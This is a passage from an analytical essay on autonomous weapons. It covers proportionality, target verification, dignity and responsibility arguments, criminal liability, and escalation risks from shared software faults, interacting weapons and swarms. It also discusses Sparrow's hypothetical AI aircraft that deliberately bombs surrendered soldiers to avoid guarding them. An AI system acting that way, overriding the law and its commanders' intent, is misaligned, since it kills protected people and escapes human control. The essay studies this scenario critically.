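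### Why proportionality is harder

To verify a target, an attacker needs to know what it is. To judge proportionality, they also need to know who and what is nearby, and how much military advantage destroying the target would bring. Sari concludes that people cannot finish this assessment before the weapon has chosen a target, because until then they don't know what is around the target.

The proportionality rule applies to each attack, so a commander cannot rely on the average harm expected across possible targets. Suppose an area holds ten enemy radars, nine in open desert and one beside a block of flats where a strike would kill 20 civilians. If the weapon is equally likely to hit any of them, the expected toll is two deaths per strike. A commander might reasonably accept two deaths to destroy a radar but consider 20 excessive. On the ICRC's reading, she must keep the weapon away from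 the radar beside the flats, however low the average is.

The military advantage changes too. Destroying a radar that covers the route of a planned air raid gives a greater advantage before the raid than after it. The ICRC accepts that when several strikes form part of one concerted operation, such as an assault on an air-defence system, the commander may judge the advantage of each strike as part of the whole operation. If the strikes are unconnected, she has to assess each one separately.

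Sari sees three possible solutions. One is for the weapon to send what its sensors have found to a human operator, who makes the judgement. This needs a communications link, which jamming may break, and it takes time. In his shorter article Sari calls this approach "operationally self-defeating", which seems too strong. A minute's delay would be fatal when a missile is approaching a ship, but a munition that can circle for hours can often wait for an answer, unless its target is about to move or switch off.

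Another option is to automate the judgement. Sari reports almost universal agreement that current AI cannot make it. Better software might count the people near a target more accurately than a tired analyst can. It would still need a rule for comparing their lives with a military gain, and someone would have to write it before knowing the circumstances. The software would then be applying that person's judgement about imagined cases to a real one that might differ in ways nobody had considered.

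The remaining option is to program the weapon to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This avoids having to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, but it works only if the weapon's sensors can detect the risk. A sensor that registers only radar signals cannot detect a block of flats. The weapon must also break off when only civilian objects are at risk, because damage to them counts in the proportionality assessment.

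How much this restriction limits a weapon's military usefulness depends on where it is used. Suppose a warhead endangers everything within 50 metres, a circle of about 0.008 square kilometres. On farmland with 20 civilian houses, sheds and vehicles per square kilometre, scattered at random, the circle would contain none of them about 85 per cent of the time. In a town with 1,000 per square kilometre, it would contain none less than once in 2,000 attempts. A weapon programmed this way could still be used in the countryside but would be almost useless in the town, where a proportionality judgement is needed most.

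Martin (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality*, thinks lawyers have focused on whether autonomous weapons can comply with the law and neglected whether the law itself needs to change.

### Indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks

Customary law bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. A separate rule bans indiscriminate attacks, which a commander can carry out with a lawful weapon.

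The ICRC argues that the first ban covers autonomous weapons whose behavior users cannot understand, predict or explain, because users would launch them without knowing what they will hit. It is especially concerned about weapons whose machine-learning software can change how they behave after activation, since they may behave differently in an attack than they did in testing.

Some campaigners go further and argue that no fully autonomous weapon can meet the legal standards. The international lawyer Schmitt replied to Human Rights Watch that if this were true, the weapons would already be unlawful and would not need a new ban. Wood (2025) argues that the principle of distinction is mainly about how people use weapons, so it cannot justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future autonomous weapons. The launcher example supports Wood, since the same weapon is usually right when there are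 few lorries around and mostly wrong when there are many. But his argument does not extend to a weapon that rewrites its own target profile, because no test could establish where it would be safe to use.

The ICRC's example of an indiscriminate attack is sending a weapon against a type of troop carrier when the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. The ICRC does not say how likely such strikes must be. Even in the favourable case with 20 lorries, there is a one-in-three chance that the weapon will match at least one of them to its target profile. If any foreseeable error made an attack indiscriminate, hardly any weapon could be used lawfully, even with a person aiming it. The rule must therefore allow some risk of error, and states have not agreed how much.

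### Warships, houses and people

Verifying a target before launch is easiest when its status is unlikely to change, as with warships, tanks, military radars and other objects that are military by nature. These objects also tend to look or sound unlike civilian ones. The ICRC notes that a weapon searching for the signature of a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship.

An ordinary house becomes a military objective only through use, for example when soldiers fire from its windows. If they leave and a family returns, it is a civilian object again, even though the building looks the same. A weapon therefore cannot determine the house's legal status by recognising the building. Targets that are military by purpose are even harder to identify, because their status depends on what the enemy intends to do. A bridge may qualify because troops are about to cross it, which nobody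 can tell from its shape.

Small differences in a person's behaviour can decide whether he is a lawful target. Someone carrying weapons out of an army base is still a protected civilian if he is stealing them to sell, but may be a lawful target if he is taking them to the enemy. Both acts look the same on camera. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may, for a moment, move much like one preparing to fire. States also disagree about the white flag, which Belgium and France regard as a sign of surrender, and Canada and the United States as a request to talk.

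A person's legal status can change within seconds if he is wounded. A soldier whom a weapon has correctly identified may be unconscious by the time it strikes, and attacking him would then be unlawful. The ICRC therefore finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It adds that using weapons that cannot recognise surrender or helplessness, especially in large numbers, might also breach the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors.

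An autonomous weapon that targets people differs from artillery, which is lawful even though it cannot recognise a white flag either. A gunner firing at a distant trench has usually not seen the man who is trying to surrender. The autonomous weapon has detected and selected the individual man it attacks, and it attacks him because its target profile does not account for surrender. The same problem arises when the target is an object. A tank's crew can surrender too, and a weapon that recognises only tanks will not detect them climbing out with their hands up.

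The ICRC says autonomous weapons are now used against objects, and it wants states to ban those that target people before anyone develops them. It may already be too late for that. Sari's *Autonomous Lethal Drones / Autonóm, halálos drónok* discusses a New Scientist report of June 2026 that Ukraine had used fully autonomous drones against Russian soldiers in a single test in mid-2024. The report's source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of a Ukrainian drone company. If he is right, such weapons were used against soldiers more than a year before the ICRC published its paper.

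## Moral reasons for keeping the choice of target with people

Using a weapon could comply with every rule of the law of armed conflict and still be wrong. The Martens Clause, which dates from 1899, leaves room for this possibility. In cases that no treaty covers, the clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) notes debate over whether the clause can make a weapon unlawful or only offers ethical guidance.

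People who want humans to keep choosing targets cite the dignity of the person killed, the need for someone to answer for the death, and a soldier's ability to hold fire.

### Dignity

The argument from dignity can be set out as follows:

1. Killing someone respects their dignity only if a person has recognised that a life is at stake and judged that there is reason to take it.
2. A weapon that matches sensor data to a target profile recognises and judges nothing.
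3. When such a weapon selects a human target, no person has considered that target either.
4. The weapon's user therefore wrongs whoever it kills, even an enemy soldier whom the law allows her to kill.

In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Christof Heyns (2013) asked whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they obey the law and save lives overall. If it is, he wrote, no other consideration can justify using them. He compared the question with legal systems' reluctance to try people in their absence. Heyns also cited the philosopher Peter Asaro, who regards any killing without a human decision as arbitrary. Kahn (2022) quotes Asaro's 2012 statement that we "cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life".

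One objection is that shells and mines understand nothing either. Shells are the better example, because Heyns thinks states banned anti-personnel mines partly for this reason. A gunner who fires at a trench has usually never seen the men in it and has not considered any of them individually. If dignity requires individual consideration, most artillery fire violates it, and the argument gives no special reason to object to autonomous weapons. Amanda Sharkey (2018), a computer scientist, similarly concluded that these weapons can violate dignity but are not unique in doing so.

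A defender of the argument can reply that the gunner knows there are men in that trench and means to kill them, whereas someone who launches an autonomous weapon may not know whether it will find anybody. This reply saves the argument by weakening its first premise, which now requires only that someone has considered the people attacked at least as a group. The argument then counts against sending a weapon to search a district for fighters, but hardly against using one confined to a trench that its user has been watching.

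It is also unclear that a soldier has any interest in whether a person or a machine selected him, since he loses his life either way. One answer is that a process can wrong someone without changing the outcome. A judge who convicts a guilty man without reading the file wrongs him, although the verdict is correct. But enemy soldiers have never had a right to a hearing before being attacked, as a defendant does before being convicted.

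Surveys that the ICRC cites suggest that people care about the process. In 2015, the Open Roboethics Initiative asked 1,000 people in 49 countries whether they would rather face a remote-controlled weapon or an autonomous one, and 60 per cent chose the remote-controlled one. They may have expected a human operator to make fewer mistakes. A 2017 survey of the American public and staff of the Dutch defence ministry is more informative, because it compared weapons whose strikes had the same consequences. Lack of respect for dignity was still one of the main objections to the autonomous weapons. This is good evidence of what people want, but it does not establish that the process wrongs those who are killed.

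Philosophers and campaigners disagree about whether dignity justifies a ban. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* puts dignity first in its case for one, which has the advantage that better sensors cannot make the argument obsolete. Kahn prefers restrictions and thinks a weapon can show basic respect for dignity by acting as a responsible combatant would. Dignity seems to be a reason not to let a weapon select people its user knows nothing about, but it is a weak basis for an absolute prohibition because the same principle would condemn much ordinary shelling.

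### Responsibility

In *Killer robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) imagined an aircraft controlled by advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned or misread its orders. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot who did this with a war crime, but it is hard to say whom they should charge for the aircraft's attack.

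Sparrow's argument starts from the premise that nobody can fight a just war unless someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it. This is the least that we owe an enemy, he thinks, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He then rules out the candidates:

- The programmers cannot fairly answer for the bombing if they warned buyers of the risk, or if the machine learned to act in ways they could not predict. Parents do not answer for what their grown-up children do.
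- The commander cannot, because her orders did not determine what the machine chose.
- The machine cannot, because holding it responsible would mean punishing it, and nobody can punish something that does not suffer.

Using such a weapon is therefore unfair either to the people it kills or to the officer who takes the blame.

Sparrow himself limits the argument. He accepts that using a merely unpredictable weapon is like firing long-range artillery, where the commander is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. He put the autonomous weapons of 2007 in that category, so his argument does not apply to the radar-hunting Harpy, which has no ends of its own.

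The step about the commander is the easiest to attack, because people can be responsible for risks. A man who drops bricks from a motorway bridge without looking does not control whether he hits a car, or which one, but nobody excuses him, because he controls whether bricks fall on the road. Similarly, a commander who orders a weapon to patrol a region does not control whether it bombs a particular column. But the weapon can bomb someone only if she gives the order, so she controls the risk and can be held responsible for imposing it.

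That is a good reply, but answering for a risk is different from deserving blame for the result. The man on the bridge had no excuse. Suppose the commander's weapon had passed every test and she had good reasons to launch it. She still has to explain herself, and perhaps apologise, but she does not deserve punishment, whereas a pilot who bombed the same column would. Sparrow can say that this missing blame is the gap. His critics can point out that brake failures also kill people when nobody deserves punishment, and nobody concludes that driving is wrong. That comparison works for a malfunction, but less well for Sparrow's aircraft, which did not malfunction.

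Sparrow's argument depends on a weapon that makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them, an idea Michael Robillard considers incoherent in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017). He argues that a weapon that really decides is responsible for its decisions, and that otherwise its behaviour comes from the people who designed, approved and used it. He writes that there are no killer robots, "just us", in a blog post titled *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017).

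Sparrow's paper contains a possible answer to Robillard. Child soldiers make decisions that their commanders do not fully control, though the children are too young to be responsible for what they do. It is therefore possible to decide without being responsible. But a child has a mind, and nobody has shown that targeting software has anything comparable, so Robillard is probably right about the weapons now in use.

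However, tracing the fault to people does not show which person is responsible. Heyns lists programmers, manufacturers, commanders, the subordinates who deploy the weapon and political leaders, each of whom could blame another. The same problem can arise without an autonomous weapon, as it did at Minab if Bloomberg is right that several people's failures contributed to the strike on the school.

Two replies move away from the question of who is to blame. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that the weapons should be judged by whether they redistribute risk fairly, and they think some could. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, worries less about machines that act for themselves than about commanders who use them as a pretext for giving up responsibility. The ICRC mentions a related effect, the "moral buffer", in which operators treat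 the computer as an authority and shift responsibility to it. Filler's concern is the most convincing form of the argument because it needs no theory of machine minds, but it is also the easiest to address, since an army can make a named officer answer for each weapon.

### Criminal liability

To convict an officer, a criminal court usually needs proof of her state of mind, as well as proof that harm occurred and that she was in charge. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a person must normally act with intent and knowledge. For a consequence of her actions, it is enough that she is aware it will occur in the ordinary course of events. In the case of Thomas Lubanga, the court's appeals judges interpreted this to mean virtual certainty.

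Suppose a commander launches a weapon with a 4 per cent chance of striking a civilian lorry, and it strikes one. She did not want this and was far from certain it would happen, so she has probably not committed the crime of intentionally attacking civilians. An official who approves 100 such launches should expect four to strike civilian lorries. The chance that none will is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or less than 2 per cent, so the official is almost certain that the weapons will hit civilians somewhere. Any government that begins an air campaign is also almost certain of this, and that knowledge alone is not a crime.

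Other courts have accepted less than certainty. In the case of Stanislav Galić, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly. On that standard, a commander who sent a weapon among 1,000 lorries, knowing that two in three of its matches would be wrong, might well be guilty. The legal gap is therefore widest where the risk was small or the commander did not understand it.

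Command responsibility fills little of this gap. It makes a commander liable if she knew, or should have known, that a subordinate planned a crime and she failed to prevent or punish it. A weapon does not plan crimes, and Heyns doubts whether commanders will understand the programming well enough to be liable. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, draws on the legal scholar Neha Jain to look for other existing doctrines that might help. Under one of these, a person who tricks a nurse into giving a patient poison is guilty, although the nurse is innocent. A commander who deliberately used a weapon to kill civilians would be guilty by the same reasoning, but the gap does not arise in her case because she intended the crime.

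Heyns suggests measures such as assigning responsibility before a weapon is used, recording its operations and reviewing the footage of every lethal attack. He also suggests relying more on the responsibility of states, which can owe compensation even when no individual is guilty. This would help protect the right to a remedy, which Human Rights Watch argues in *Shaking the Foundations* that these weapons threaten. Suing a manufacturer would help less, because victims would often have to bring the case in a foreign country without the money to do so. An officer could volunteer in advance to take the blame, but accepting punishment would not make the officer guilty.

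### Restraint

George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, later described not shooting at an enemy soldier who ran along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell admitted that he was a poor shot, but said he held his fire partly because of the trousers. The man was a lawful target and would have fitted any reasonable profile of an enemy soldier.

According to the argument from restraint, people sometimes spare those they may lawfully kill, and it is good that they do. A weapon attacks whatever fits its target profile, so giving it the decision removes the chance that someone will be spared. Citing the philosopher Alexander Leveringhaus, the ICRC points out that a person can decline to attack even when a target fits the description. Heyns adds that soldiers can do better than the law's minimum standards, while a machine built to meet those standards will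 do no more. Refusal can also matter on a larger scale, since troops may refuse to fire on demonstrators, whereas robots would carry out the order.

The same freedom allows people to kill out of fear or revenge. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose work Heyns describes, proposed building an "ethical governor" into military robots to make them comply with the law. Heyns also reports the argument that robots can wait before firing. A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot at once to stay alive, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first.

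This is a serious objection, but much of it supports remote control as well as autonomy, because an operator in a distant building is not afraid for her life and can still choose to spare someone. Nor does calmness necessarily make killing more humane. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, reply that the favourable accounts are too idealised. They argue that autonomous killing dehumanises its users as well as its targets, and that routine and official authorisation wear down moral restraint.

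### What evidence would settle the comparison

Whether machines would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do is a factual question. In 2018, the ICRC called claims of reduced risk contentious because there was no evidence to support them, and nobody seems to have published a proper comparison since. Hit rates for Ukrainian drones are no substitute because they do not show whom the drones hit.

A useful study would put soldiers and weapons in the same kinds of encounter under the same rules, and have independent investigators establish afterwards who had been there. If soldiers attacked wrongly in 2 per cent of encounters and the weapon in 1 per cent, researchers would need about 2,300 encounters for each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Exercises could provide that many encounters, but they could not reproduce the fear that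 much of the case for robots is about.

Restraint is harder to measure, because military records rarely mention people whom soldiers chose not to shoot. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters soldiers wrongly kill 20 civilians and spare 30 enemy fighters, while a weapon wrongly kills 10 civilians and spares no fighters. The weapon halves civilian deaths but raises total deaths by 20. More data would not settle which result is better. Heyns also worries that governments may go to war more readily if their own soldiers are safe. Total deaths could then rise even if each war killed fewer people, and a comparison of encounters would not show this.

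### A weapon that errs less often than any soldier

Suppose there were evidence that the best soldier attacks wrongly in one encounter in 100 and the weapon in one in 1,000. Over 10,000 encounters, relying on soldiers instead of the weapon would then lead to at least 90 more wrongful attacks.

The argument from dignity still holds, because it never depended on accuracy, but acting on it would now mean accepting many more mistaken killings. The victims of those 90 attacks have dignity too, and most would presumably rather be alive than have a human consider their case. Respect for enemy fighters can hardly require an army to accept so many mistakes.

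The argument from responsibility is weaker. A commander who chooses the most accurate weapon available takes a very defensible risk, so she deserves little blame for the few wrongful deaths that remain. Those deaths look more like bad luck than a reason to prefer soldiers whom a court could punish but who make ten times as many mistakes. Simpson and Müller's question about fairness would still apply, for instance if the weapon protected its users by shifting the remaining danger onto farmers.

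The argument from restraint is easier to defend than the other two because it does not depend on weapons making errors. The man holding up his trousers was a lawful target, so a weapon that made no errors would still have shot him.

The army could also let the software block attacks that it classifies as wrongful while a person decides on the rest. If the software and the person erred independently, both would be wrong in only one encounter in 100,000. In practice their errors overlap, because a poor image can mislead both and people tend to defer to machines. Even so, high accuracy is a reason to remove people only where they are too slow or make the results worse.

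### A weapon that attacks only unmanned equipment

The argument from dignity does not apply to a weapon that sinks unmanned boats in a stretch of sea with no people, unless someone might be inside or beside the target. The ICRC accordingly thinks that ethical concerns might limit even weapons aimed at objects, depending on the danger to human life. In *Targeting people* (2019), which supports a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, Article 36 says that many of the same objections apply to weapons aimed at objects, but accepts that using such weapons may be justifiable in limited circumstances.

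Responsibility still matters to some extent, because if the weapon sinks a neutral country's survey boat, the owners will want an explanation and compensation. The state that used the weapon can provide both without finding a guilty individual, so their claim is a reason to keep good records but not to have a person choose each boat.

An officer can have reasons to hold fire even when the target is an object, such as a boat, that is not owed mercy. During a crisis, sinking a rival's boat might start a war, so an officer who knows that talks are under way may let it pass. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* makes the related point that arguments for a ban are not generally limited to lethal weapons, because they can include threats to peace and global stability.

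### Selection or attack

The arguments from dignity and responsibility mainly support human control over selection, because they require that someone has considered the target and can explain the choice. A pilot who locks a drone onto a soldier meets this requirement, even if software flies the drone for the last few hundred metres. A person who presses the fire button for a target that software chose meets it only if they also considered that target.

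The possibility of restraint is a reason for people to control selection, since an officer may leave a lawful target off a list, but it is mainly a reason for them to control the attack. The reason to spare someone often appears at the last moment, so it is not enough for a person to have chosen him as a target an hour earlier. Taken strictly, this argument would also count against a shell in flight or a drone whose pilot has lost the link. It is more plausible as a reason to make the decision as late as practicable than as a reason to ban every weapon that cannot be recalled.

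When the targets are people, moral reasons therefore support human control over both functions, though accuracy still matters. With the unmanned boats, the main remaining reason supports human control over whether to open fire at all. An officer can exercise that control by deciding when to switch the weapon on and off, without choosing individual boats.

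## When many autonomous weapons operate at once

An officer who decides when to switch an autonomous weapon on and off keeps some control over force, even if she picks none of the targets. But if several hundred weapons are in the air and some are out of radio contact, she may not be able to switch them off before they do most of their damage. An army with thousands of autonomous weapons might therefore lose control over the use of force by losing control of their critical functions, even though this does not follow for a single well-confined weapon.

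### Four levels of force

"The use of force" can mean one strike, a fight between opposing units (an engagement), an operation lasting days or weeks, or a state's resort to force. Different people normally control each.

| Level | Who normally controls it | How automation across a force could weaken that control |
|---|---|---|
| One strike | A pilot, a crew or whoever activates the weapon | The weapon selects the target |
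| A fight between units | The local commander | The two sides' weapons react to each other faster than she can give orders |
| An operation | A headquarters | The same fault appears in every weapon it has sent out |
| A state's resort to force | Political leaders | A strike that no leader ordered starts the fighting |

People can control one level without controlling the others. Ministers who decide to go to war control the resort to force but choose hardly any targets. A gunner may aim every shot carefully in a war that neither government wanted.

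Failures at the lowest level usually don't spread to higher ones. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, points out that the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 did not change the course of the war. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he asks what might have happened if nobody could have stopped the Patriots after their first mistakes.

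### One fault in every unit

Scharre compares weapons by their "damage potential", meaning the harm a weapon could do from when it starts to fail until a person corrects it. Damage potential depends on the weapon's warhead, ammunition, range and speed of attack, and on how long the correction takes. For a whole force, he adds up the damage potential of all weapons of the same type, because a software flaw in one is probably in the others too.

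Suppose a faulty update makes 200 radar-hunting drones mistake friendly radars for enemy ones. Each drone carries four missiles and fires one at a friendly radar every ten minutes. If headquarters notices and recalls the drones after half an hour, they will have fired about 600 missiles. If jamming blocks the recall, they will fire all 800, whereas a single drone with the same fault could fire only four.

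A shared fault can also stay hidden for a long time. If an army has 1,000 weapons, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on any given day, one will fail per day on average. If they fail independently, more than five will fail on only about one day in 1,700. If they all share one flaw, all 1,000 will fail together on one day in 1,000, and none will fail on the other days. The average is the same, but an army whose weapons share the flaw has a 69 per cent chance of seeing no failures in its first year.

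Scharre expects such failures because of the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". According to Perrow, when a system's parts affect one another quickly and in too many ways to foresee, even rare accidents become inevitable over a long enough period. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for example, a leaking seal, a closed valve and a stuck valve combined within 13 seconds. The operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover the stuck valve, partly because its indicator light had also failed.

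People make mistakes too, but Scharre thinks thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. A shared mistake is more likely if they all rely on the same information, as reviewers apparently did before the Minab school strike.

The best military evidence for repeated faults is a near miss. A day after a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado, an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. Scharre thinks the error behind the Tornado's loss could well have recurred if people had been unable to halt the system, but that the cause of the later F/A-18 shootdown was too unusual to repeat. His reading is reasonable, but a few incidents do not show that a whole fleet would attack its own side.

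### When opposing weapons react to each other

Two programs that each seem restrained can produce an escalating fight. In an invented example, side A's weapons fire back an average of 1.5 strikes for each incoming strike, and side B's fire back 0.6. Each exchange is 0.9 times as large as the one before (1.5 × 0.6), so the fighting dies down. If B updates its software to fire back 0.8 strikes, the factor rises to 1.2, and after ten exchanges the fighting is about six times as intense as at the start.

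B's engineers could not have discovered this by testing their own weapons, which still return less than one strike for each strike they receive. They would also need to know A's program, which A keeps secret. The speed of the weapons determines whether anyone can intervene, although it does not cause the growth. If each exchange takes 30 seconds, commanders have five minutes before the fighting is six times as intense, compared with ten hours if each exchange takes an hour.

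The usual comparison is with the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell nearly 10 per cent within minutes. American regulators concluded that one program had made a huge sale in 20 minutes instead of several hours, and that high-speed trading programs had reacted to it. Others dispute this explanation, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Scharre concludes that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

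Markets also have regulators who can halt trading. After 2010 they introduced more automatic "circuit breakers", which tripped more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. Scharre says that nobody can call a time-out in war, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that market crashes cost only money.

Other differences, however, make war look less dangerous than trading. A trading program can act thousands of times a second, while a cruise missile flying at 1,100 kilometres an hour takes about five and a half minutes to cover 100 kilometres. Weapons also run out of ammunition. The comparison with trading therefore fits a close-range fight better than a whole operation, in which commanders will usually have some time between exchanges.

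American writers have called combat that moves too fast for people to control "hyperwar", and Chinese writers have called it a battlefield "singularity". CNAS (2021) warns that people might then lose control over escalation and find it harder to end a war.

### RAND's war game

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, explored this danger through a war game in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game was set in a future where China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counter its power, and every side had autonomous systems. Players chose how much autonomy to give their systems and used that choice to signal resolve.

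The speed of the systems led to unintended escalation. In RAND's interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said that the machines escalated in ways people "didn't expect and couldn't manage". Her team had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring. But the game escalated, and Wong said it became "a different game" after the first human deaths.

The game used a single scenario with imaginary weapons, whose behaviour depended on what the designers and players thought such weapons would do. It shows that a crisis could plausibly unfold this way, but not how likely that is. RAND called the work exploratory and recommended more games.

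The finding that players used autonomy as a signal may be the more reliable result, because it concerns people rather than imaginary machines. A government that wants to look determined has a reason to give up some control, since an opponent may be more afraid of weapons that nobody is restraining. Leaders then still control the decision to automate, but they make it partly because it reduces their later control.

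### Swarms

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another instead of each having its own operator. Each drone can follow its instructions while the swarm as a whole does something its commander ruled out.

Suppose a commander sends out 30 single-use drones and limits them to six strikes in total. The drones keep a shared count by radio. Before any of them has struck, jamming splits the swarm into five groups of six, and each group starts keeping its own count. Each group's count allows six strikes, so all 30 drones may attack. Inspecting the drones individually would not reveal the problem, because none of them has malfunctioned.

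Engineers could prevent this by assigning the six strikes to particular drones before launch. But if the enemy shot those drones down, the others could not replace them, and the ability to replace losses is one of the main reasons to use a swarm. Engineers could also program the drones to stop attacking when they lose contact, but then an enemy could disable the swarm by jamming its communications.

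*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) raises a particular concern about how an armed drone behaves after it loses its swarm or leader. It adds that people may be unable to follow a swarm's "reasoning", either to supervise it during an attack or to correct it afterwards. So far, these concerns mostly apply to future weapons. Russian V2U drones reportedly stay in groups, but flying together is much simpler than dividing up targets. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reports that weapons able to identify, rank and pursue several kinds of target without human involvement had not appeared by the end of 2025.

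### A strike mistaken for a decision

Launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force, because the weapon cannot come back. Scharre contrasts it with a hypothetical radar-hunting drone that returns to base, which a government might send to patrol a tense border before any fighting. If the drone destroyed a radar that matched its target profile, it could start a war that no leader had decided on, even if the match was correct and the radar was of a kind that would be a lawful target in wartime.

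The other government would then have to guess whether anyone had ordered the strike. The drone's owner could say that it was an accident, but a government that had attacked deliberately might say the same. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", modelled on an earlier agreement about incidents at sea, through which states would share information about autonomous systems. An explanation would be easier to believe if the other side already knew how the drone worked.

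A person can sometimes avoid a disaster by asking what the other side would plausibly intend. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system signalled that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought nobody would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

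Petrov's reasoning would be less useful against autonomous weapons. He could dismiss an attack that made no sense because a real one would have needed an order from someone. An autonomous weapon can carry out a real attack that makes no sense, so an officer who sees one cannot conclude that it is a false alarm, only that it may be unintended.

An attempt to de-escalate can also be misread. Burgess Laird, in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), imagines a government that reduces its attacks to allow for talks. Its opponent's weapons, programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity, treat the lull as a chance to advance.

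Laird also describes a hypothetical war around 2030 in which NATO sends swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic, to help drive back an invasion. Moscow might fear that NATO was really trying to disable Russia's nuclear forces, which rely on some of the same networks, and might consider using nuclear weapons before it lost them. This danger is serious, but it could arise even if NATO's commanders intended every strike. Crewed bombers might cause the same fear, although swarms could leave Moscow less time to think.

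A mistaken strike need not lead to a wider war. An article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, cites the USS Vincennes's shootdown of an Iranian airliner in 1988. Iran's leaders called the attack deliberate and urged their people to fight America. But people, rather than an autonomous weapon, had decided to fire, and about two weeks later Iran accepted a United Nations ceasefire resolution in its war with Iraq.

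### Whether losing machines makes a crisis calmer

Some experimental evidence suggests that governments tolerate losing machines. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to respond after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. In four teams' scenario, the aircraft was a drone. In the other three teams' scenario, it was a similar aircraft with four people aboard. All three teams that lost the crewed aircraft recommended military strikes, while none of the teams that lost a drone did.

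Seven teams are too few for much statistical confidence, but the result would be unlikely by chance alone. If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes whichever aircraft they had lost, random assignment had a one in 35 chance of giving the crewed aircraft to exactly those three. Lin-Greenberg also notes that Russia publicly ignored Turkey's shooting down of a Russian drone in October 2015, but bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month.

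The Forge gives counterexamples in which drones contributed to escalation. In February 2018, Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone and bombed the Syrian airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel attacked air defences and other military positions near Damascus. In 2019, after Iran destroyed an American Global Hawk drone, President Trump ordered a strike but then cancelled it, and the United States used cyberattacks instead.

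These cases fit Lin-Greenberg's results better than The Forge suggests. The 2018 exchange escalated after Israel lost a crewed aircraft, and in 2019 Trump mentioned the absence of a crew when he explained why the loss mattered less. The cases do show that losing a machine does not guarantee restraint. The evidence is also limited to remotely piloted drones. Lin-Greenberg studied how people respond when an enemy destroys their machine, so his results do not show how they would respond if an enemy's machine killed their soldiers, which is when RAND's game changed.

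Governments may also start more confrontations if they risk losing drones rather than people, as Lin-Greenberg himself argued in a talk described in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*. If a government has ten confrontations in a decade and each has a 10 per cent chance of leading to war, it should expect one war. If drones reduce that chance to 3 per cent but lead to 40 confrontations, it should expect 1.2.

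Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*. They generously assume that autonomous weapons cause no more civilian casualties than conventional warfare does. Even so, a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers faces less political backlash for attacking. This makes small conflicts between strong rivals more likely, and some may grow. It also makes it easier for a strong state to invade a weaker one, which may turn to terrorism because it cannot deter the invader by killing its soldiers. Better weapons make the problem worse by further reducing the attacker's losses.

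This argument is plausible, but it is not an experimental result. It describes a change in what leaders want more than a loss of control. A president who starts a war because he expects few losses still controls the resort to force. He loses that control only if his small war escalates into a large one he did not choose.

### How far limits can contain a failure

The same fault does much less harm in a weapon that can search only briefly. Scharre compares anti-radar weapons that might use identical targeting software. HARM flies for only about four and a half minutes, so a fault is unlikely to cause more than one wrong strike before the crew stops firing. Like HARM, a Harpy can hit only one target, but it searches for hours. If a unit launches one every five minutes and the first strikes a friendly radar after an hour, 12 more are in the air, and the unit may be unable to recall them. An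 autonomous drone with several missiles could make several mistakes in one flight.

An army can limit the harm from a fault by launching fewer weapons at once, giving them less time and a smaller area to search, and waiting for the first results before sending more. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* notes that the danger of weapons rapidly attacking their own side encourages armed forces to keep people in the chain of decisions. The ICRC proposes limiting the scale of the weapons' use and requiring a way to deactivate them or make them self-destruct.

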